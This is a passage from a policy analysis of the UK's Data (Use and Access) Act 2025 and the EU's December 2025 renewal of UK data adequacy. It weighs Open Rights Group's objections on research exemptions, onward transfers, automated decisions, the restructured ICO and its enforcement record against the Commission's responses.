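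The institute also objected to a new exemption from the duty to tell people when their data is reused for research, which applies if telling them would take "disproportionate effort". EU law already has a similar exemption for data that an organisation did not collect directly from the person, so scraping is a poor example of what changed. The new exemption extends this to data that the organisation did collect directly. An AI company might rely on the exemption to train a model on its customers' messages, but it would struggle to show disproportionate effort if it could easily email those customers. It would also have to protect their interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information it would otherwise have given them.

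The EDPB considered this exemption compatible with essential equivalence, and its opinion has no section on the definition of research. ORG was concerned enough about the British research rules to suggest in its summary that the EU explore a way to shield European data from them.

### Special category data

Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and certain other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Section 74 of the DUA Act lets ministers add new types of data to this list, and later remove those additions or change the exceptions that apply to them.

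Delli Santi thought that ministers could use this power to weaken the existing protection. In his example, they would first add "membership to a political party" as a new type, then use their power over added types to lift the prohibition. Party membership would then lose the protection it now has as information about political opinions.

The text of the Act makes this unlikely to work. Ministers can lift the prohibition only for "added processing", meaning processing that the prohibition covers "by virtue of" their own regulations. Article 9 already protects party membership because it reveals political opinions. If ministers added it and then removed it, the original protection should remain. Party membership also probably can't be an "additional" type, as the Act requires, because the list already covers it.

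Delli Santi could reply that the Act allows ministers to take added processing out of "that prohibition", a phrase that might mean the whole of Article 9. But the government's explanatory notes say that the power cannot remove existing categories or change their conditions, and courts can use such notes to resolve ambiguity. Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) also reads the section as letting ministers add categories and possibly remove those additions later. The Commission took the same view, and the EDPB's opinion has no section on the matter.

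This is the weakest of ORG's objections to the rules on using and transferring data. A future government could remove protections an earlier one had added, such as those for data from brain implants, but that would only return the law to its present level. The law firm Stevens & Bolton noted that ministers had not yet defined any new categories.

### Onward transfers

If the British government approves data transfers to a country that the EU has not approved, European data could reach that country through the UK without extra safeguards.

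British ministers used to apply a test modelled on the EU's. Under the DUA Act, they may approve a country if its standard of protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's. The Act lists factors they must consider, including human rights, the powers of the country's data protection authority and how people can seek redress. Delli Santi objected that the new list does not mention access to data by police and intelligence agencies, or require the data protection authority to be independent. It also accepts "judicial or non-judicial" redress, so a country might pass without giving people access to a court.

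The EDPB made much the same criticism and added that the list no longer mentions the country's case law. It considered an independent authority and enforceable rights necessary for onward transfers, and asked the Commission to explain its assessment.

The Commission replied that the list keeps the "core elements" of the old one and is not exhaustive. British officials had confirmed that ministers would consider government access where it affects the overall standard of protection, and would treat case law as essential. The explanatory notes contain a similar statement about government access. These assurances are useful but less secure than a duty in the Act, especially on government access, the issue that ended Safe Harbor and the Privacy Shield. The Commission did not explain what would happen if a country's regulator lacked independence.

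Ministers may also consider "the desirability of facilitating transfers" to and from the UK. Delli Santi feared that they could approve a country for reasons unrelated to data protection. The ICO had asked for clearer wording when the same idea appeared in the DPDI Bill, and the EDPB found the text "not entirely clear". The Commission clarified in its final decision that ministers can consider the desirability of transfers only if the country also passes the data protection test.

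The EDPB also questioned ministers' new power to approve transfers to a single company in a country that has no general approval. It did not see how they could judge such a company adequate, for example on redress, which depends partly on the country's courts. The Commission did not answer this objection.

A company can still send data abroad without government approval if it uses safeguards such as standard contracts. EU law requires that people have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. Under the new British rule, the sender must provide the safeguards and, "acting reasonably and proportionately", consider that the data protection test is met. Delli Santi argued that this shifts attention from how well the data is protected to how the sender behaves. A company that made a careful but mistaken assessment might comply with British law even if people had no remedy abroad. The Commission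 answered that the standard of protection is the same as for government approvals, but this does not settle who bears the risk of an honest mistake.

By December 2025 the UK had been cautious in using its power to approve countries. Since 2021 it had approved South Korea and US companies certified under the British extension to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU has its own adequacy decisions for both.

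### Automated decisions

The June letter to Commissioner McGrath had also criticised the new rules on automated decisions, which have no chapter in ORG's study. The old Article 22, like the EU's, barred organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone, with limited exceptions. The DUA Act keeps this prohibition for decisions that use special category data, again with exceptions, and for decisions that rely on recognised legitimate interests. Other decisions can be fully automated, so a lender can let software reject applicants based on their income and payment history. The lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

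The EDPB called this a departure from the previous framework but accepted that the required safeguards ensure adequate protection. Because the approach is untested and technologies such as AI are developing quickly, it asked the Commission to say more about the likely effects in practice.

The Commission argued that the change would rarely affect European data, because the EU company that collected the data would usually make the decision itself and would have to follow EU law. This argument is convincing when a French bank uses a British firm to store its records, but less so when a British company receives data from a European partner and makes its own decisions about the people concerned.

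Ministers can also make regulations defining when a decision involves "meaningful human involvement". The EDPB found the scope of this power unclear. The Commission pointed out that ministers must consult the ICO and get approval from both Houses of Parliament, and that they cannot amend the article containing the safeguards. But that article applies only to decisions without meaningful human involvement. If ministers decided that a quick look at the software's recommendation counted as meaningful involvement, people would lose the safeguards for those decisions without any change to the article.

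## The renewal of December 2025 and its first year

The European Commission adopted both renewed decisions on 19 December 2025, eight days before the old ones would have lapsed. The GDPR decision now expires on 27 December 2031. Britain must hold a general election before then, so a different government may come to hold the powers that worried ORG.

### The terms

At least every four years, the European Commission must review whether UK data protection is still adequate. For each review, it should meet British officials and the regulator, ask about any concerns that campaigners or the press have raised, and publish a report. If protection is still adequate, the Commission should begin work on an extension at least six months before the decision expires. The extension would normally last four years.

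The Commission can also act between reviews, as it could under the 2021 decision. The government has up to three months to fix a problem, or longer if it is complicated, before the Commission starts the procedure to suspend, repeal or narrow the decision. The Commission can also attach conditions to transfers, and in an emergency it can do any of this immediately. One possible trigger given in the decision is British approval of another country that does not protect European data properly.

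The decision also contains two warnings. First, the Commission calls the UK's continued membership of the European Convention on Human Rights a particularly important part of its assessment. Second, it objects that the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), an international scheme that certifies companies' privacy practices, give people no enforceable rights, and says that accepting the scheme as a basis for transfers would undermine the protection of European data. The UK became an associate member of the forum that runs the scheme in July 2023, but a certificate is not a legal basis for sending data out of the UK.

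### ORG's verdict

After the renewal, Delli Santi called the outcome a "mixed bag" in an EDRi article, *UK adequacy decision*. He thought the Commission still underestimated ministers' powers and had accepted weak assurances about onward transfers and the regulator's independence. But he welcomed the expiry date, the two warnings and what he described as a new section on monitoring.

Little of this was new, since the July draft already had the same expiry date and both warnings. The draft must also have had monitoring and review mechanisms, because delli Santi called them "underwhelming" in his September summary. The 2021 decision provided for monitoring too, but the list of things to monitor has since grown to include regulations made by ministers, the restructured regulator's handling of complaints and use of its powers, and the new regime for bulk personal datasets.

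Delli Santi also overstated the warnings when he wrote that leaving the Convention or adopting CBPR would mean "the certain halt" of data transfers. The Commission would still have to follow the procedure for suspending or repealing the decision, and companies could then use standard contractual clauses.

He was most interested in the Commission's power to add conditions, which he compared to the EU's arrangement with Japan, where companies must follow supplementary rules when they handle data from the EU. In September he had proposed something similar for the UK, starting with scientific research and data shared with the police. If British law became too weak in one of these areas, separate rules would apply to European data in that area, and the rest of the adequacy decision could survive.

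This would be less drastic than repeal, but British organisations would have to track which of their data came from the EU. That would be hard for a research database that combines records from several countries. The UK would also have to cooperate, because the Commission can make transfers conditional on extra rules but cannot itself impose those rules on British companies.

In September, Delli Santi also recommended that the EU regularly consult independent British experts, so that it would hear about changes before they became law. He pointed out that ministers could use their new powers to repair the DUA Act as well as to weaken it further, and suggested that the EU press them to repair it.

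### How quickly ministers could change the rules

According to delli Santi's summary, changes made under these powers would become law "within 28 or 40 days". The parliamentary procedure varies between the powers, and the claim fits only one of the main powers.

To approve a country for data transfers, the minister consults the regulator, makes regulations and puts them before Parliament, which has 40 days to annul them. The approval can take effect before the 40 days are over, so a change made this way could happen even faster than ORG suggested.

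Changes made under the other main powers, which cover the legal grounds, compatible purposes, special categories of data and automated decisions, become law only if both Houses vote for them.

ORG's broader complaint about scrutiny is more convincing. Parliament cannot normally amend regulations and very rarely rejects them, so a government with a secure majority could pass a change in a few weeks. The Commission expects the UK to tell it promptly about any important change, but the new rule could apply to European data for months while they discussed it. The Commission could act faster under the emergency procedure, if it were willing to use it against a large trading partner.

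In March 2026, the House of Lords debated one set of regulations under the Act, which mostly adjusted other laws for the new regulator and did not involve the powers that ORG objects to. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026) records a peer repeating the warning that the research rules could allow "corporate data mining under the guise of scientific progress".

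The deadline for challenging the renewed GDPR decision directly in the EU's General Court passed around mid-March 2026. Any new challenge now has to go through a national regulator or court and depends on a reference to the Court of Justice. Meanwhile, ORG's director was preparing a case against the ICO in Britain.

### Who controls the regulator

The ICO has legally been a single person, the Information Commissioner, but the Information Commission that replaces it will have a board. The King appoints the chair on a minister's recommendation, and the minister appoints the other non-executive members after consulting the chair. The chair and these members then choose the chief executive. The law requires fair and open competition for all these posts.

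The King can remove the chair only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it and a minister has reported serious misconduct, a conflict of interest or a similar ground. The minister can remove the other non-executive members without Parliament's approval, but only on listed grounds, and must publish the decision and give the member reasons.

Delli Santi argued that the minister's control over appointments, removals and pay would make the regulator less independent. He also claimed that ministers had already used the threat of dismissal to obtain commitments from the ICO and other regulators. After the renewal, he pointed to the departure of the Competition and Markets Authority's chair, which he called a politically motivated removal. According to his article, the EDPB had also wanted a fuller assessment of the new structure.

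The Commission relied on the formal safeguards, which are the same for the chair as those it accepted for the Information Commissioner in 2021. Ministers already recommended who should be Commissioner, so the reform changes little about how the chair is chosen. The ordinary board members better support ORG's warnings, because the minister both appoints and removes them.

Nicola Wood, the ICO's senior independent director, supports the change. She writes in her *Senior Independent Director's report* that a board will make the ICO more robust and bring it into line with most other British regulators. The comparison with other regulators is less reassuring if ORG is right about what happened at the competition authority.

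The Act provided for the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, to become the first chair of the Information Commission, but he resigned on 19 June 2026 after an investigation found that his conduct "fell short of the conduct expected from a public official", as Civil Service World's *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* reports. His deputy, Paul Arnold, took over his powers, and the science secretary, Liz Kendall, ordered an independent review of the ICO's culture and governance.

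The government appointed seven non-executive members on 15 July and began looking for a chair the same day, according to the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026). The minister therefore filled much of the board before there was a permanent chair to consult. Edwards's resignation also let ministers choose the first chair, though nothing suggests that they forced him out for political reasons.

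The Act also gives the regulator new duties. The regulator's main objective is to secure an appropriate level of data protection, taking into account the interests of individuals, organisations and the general public. It must also consider innovation, competition, crime, security and the needs of children, and publish a strategy that covers economic growth. Delli Santi thought people's rights "could get lost" among these considerations. The Commission replied that the regulator's main role is still to protect those rights, and that EU law also balances them against other interests.

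The ICO has a duty to consider innovation but does not have to put it first. Its draft strategy for 2026 to 2028 lists four priorities: children, trust in AI, public services and cyber resilience (Osborne Clarke's *Data law* (2026)). None of these is an obvious concession to business. The ICO also plans to spend proportionately less on routine and lower-risk work, but it attributes this mainly to the number of complaints it receives.

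### The enforcement figures

The renewed decision says that the ICO has handled about 40,000 complaints a year since 2021 and has issued 12 fines, 120 reprimands, 32 information notices, 12 enforcement notices, 3 assessment notices and 2 warnings. The Commission mentions some large fines, including one of £12.7 million for a social media platform that misused children's data.

ORG sees the regulator as in decline, and Delli Santi wrote of a "near total-collapse in enforcement" after the renewal. In *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026), the campaign group Good Law Project, ORG's partner in the 2026 complaint, counted nearly 40,000 complaints and two fines in the previous year. Over six years, it counted more than 220,000 complaints and an average of fewer than seven fines a year.

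The counts differ mainly because they cover different periods. The Commission says its totals cover the time since the 2021 decision, but they come from the ICO's annual reports for 2021 to 2024. They leave out later penalties, including two fines from 2025 that the Commission describes. Twelve fines in three years is an average of four a year, below the maximum of seven that the campaigners gave for their six years. Good Law Project does not list the fines it counted, so it is hard to compare the two sets more closely.

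By the Commission's figures, the ICO issued about one fine for every 10,000 complaints. That is very few, even though many complaints are unfounded or end with an apology. The figures are weaker evidence of a decline, because the Commission adds three years together, which hides any trend, and a fall to two fines in one year could be chance when the usual number is so small.

ORG has a stronger argument about the reprimands, which are non-binding formal criticisms. The ICO's policy is to fine public bodies only for the most serious breaches. In October 2024, ORG's *ICO’s failure to enforce is putting the public at risk* gave examples of breaches that led only to reprimands. Thames Valley Police received one after it disclosed information that led suspected criminals to the address of a witness, who had to move house. West Midlands Police received one after it mixed up the records of a victim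 and a suspect and sent officers to the wrong address. ORG said the force was then slow to correct its errors.

Enforcement against the Home Office matters more to EU citizens now that the adequacy decision covers immigration data. Many of them have to prove their status with an eVisa, an online Home Office record. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reports that the public sent 116,011 enquiries about eVisas between April and October 2025, 81,461 of them about errors that the Home Office had to address. The ICO had found a breach of the law in one such case. In April 2026 campaigners accused it of taking too long to decide whether to open a formal investigation into the eVisa system.

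### The complaints framework and the threatened court case

The ICO received 42,315 complaints in 2024/25 and expected between 45,000 and 55,000 the following year. It consulted on a new framework for handling them and published the result in February 2026. Under the framework, staff sort complaints by several criteria, the first being how much harm the problem has caused. They can record a complaint "for information purposes" without investigating it further.

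In the ICO's examples, a school that emails a child's medical details to all parents causes a high level of harm, while an employer that wrongly tells another company that someone has a criminal conviction, and corrects the mistake within a month, causes only moderate harm.

Jim Killock, ORG's director, threatened to take the ICO to court. His lawyers, Mishcon de Reya, set out the case in *Proposed claim for judicial review*. The UK GDPR requires the regulator to investigate complaints "to the extent appropriate". Killock accepted that the ICO can decide how far to investigate, but argued that it cannot do nothing. Sorting a complaint by harm does not show whether anyone broke the law, and unless the ICO considers that, it cannot decide whether to order the organisation to put things right.

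He relied on two post-Brexit judgments of the Court of Justice. British courts do not have to follow such judgments, but often do when the wording of the law is the same. In one, the Court held that a complaint to a regulator, unlike a petition, must be able to protect the person's rights effectively. In the other, it held that a regulator that finds a breach can leave it uncorrected only in exceptional cases.

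The main obstacle is *Delo*, a Court of Appeal judgment about an earlier complaint to the ICO. The judges held that the Commissioner must receive and consider each complaint, but then has "a broad discretion as to whether to conduct a further investigation". Killock's lawyers pointed out that the Commissioner in that case had at least formed a view on whether a breach was likely, and they read the judgment as requiring the Commissioner to do so for every complaint.

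That seems to be the best reading for complainants, but *Delo* is not explicit on this. Killock would also have to show that the framework will lead to unlawful treatment in a material number of cases. The ICO can answer that its staff look at each complaint individually and can investigate even when the harm is low. Killock's lawyers asked for an estimate of how many complaints the ICO would only record, because its impact assessment did not give one. A high figure would help his case considerably.

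The ICO rejected the argument, replying that its initial sorting counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources, according to Good Law Project's account of 13 June 2026. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that complaints were at a record high and that the ICO had to focus on those with the greatest risk of harm. Good Law Project said it would watch how the ICO handled cases over the coming months and sue if nothing changed.

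At that point the groups had not gone to court. Claimants normally have three months to seek judicial review, and that period had already passed for the February framework. If the ICO later records a person's complaint and sets it aside, that person could probably still challenge the decision.

The ICO has since revised the framework but kept its main features. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the ICO will look more closely at an organisation that attracts twelve complaints in a month. In its 2025 consultation, it gave the example of six complaints in two months. *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints* (Boguslawski and Figueiredo, 2026) reported in late July that case officers would have more freedom to archive lower-risk cases. Good Law Project had threatened to sue over this practice. It may also concern the European Commission, which said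 it would watch how the restructured regulator deals with complaints.

The ICO also expects more complaints. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days and respond without undue delay. The ICO hopes this will settle many disputes early, but people unhappy with the response can still complain to the ICO.

### The calls for evidence of July 2026

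On 15 July 2026, in the last days of Keir Starmer's government, the technology department asked for evidence on two subjects that could lead to further reform.

The first paper, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), asked whether data law still suits AI. Companies had told the government they were unsure which legal ground allowed them to use personal data on a large scale, and how to reconcile AI with the rules on collecting no more data than necessary and using it only for a stated purpose. The department asked whether new guidance would be enough or the law needed "targeted changes or more fundamental reform", and whether the rules on fairness, accuracy and responsibility for data would still work as the technology develops.

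The other paper, *Data flows you can trust* (2026), is more directly relevant to adequacy. It asked whether the UK should approve more countries in part, for example for a single sector. Partial approval would not be unusual, since the EU's own decision on the United States covers only certified companies. The paper also asked about the risks and opportunities of using certification schemes for transfers, naming CBPR as an example in a footnote. The Commission had warned the UK against this seven months earlier. The government also asked whether the data protection test, which the Commission treats as the core of the British transfer rules, was still the most proportionate approach.

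These were questions, and the paper included a promise that any new policy would take account of the free flow of data with the EU. Still, they support ORG's view that the UK might move further from EU law after the renewal. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk (2026), the wish to keep adequacy was the paramount consideration before the DUA Act and limited what ministers could change. That pressure may be weaker now that the decision is secured until 2031.

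Andy Burnham became prime minister within days and decided to abolish the technology department (Koopman, 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes responsibility for technology policy as scattered across the government. Osborne Clarke wrote at the end of July that it was unclear whether the new government would pursue either subject. Both calls stayed open until 9 September. Later that month, Privacy International published *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, which set out where the organisation thought the law was working and where it needed improvement.

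A larger change could come from Reform UK, whose leader, Nigel Farage, proposed in August 2026 to replace the UK GDPR with a law modelled on New Zealand's. He said that this would not cost the UK its adequacy status (Stan, 2026, *Reform wants to scrap GDPR. It is being sued under GDPR*). New Zealand does have an EU adequacy decision, so the claim has some basis, but the Commission would have to assess the new British law afresh, together with British surveillance powers. Reform also wants to leave the European Convention on Human Rights. New Zealand's status shows that a country can be adequate without belonging to the Convention, but the Commission's finding on the UK relies heavily on it. Delli Santi had already warned that a Farage government could use the DUA Act's powers to move away from EU rules quickly. Replacing the UK GDPR would require a new Act of Parliament, which would give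 the Commission more time to respond.
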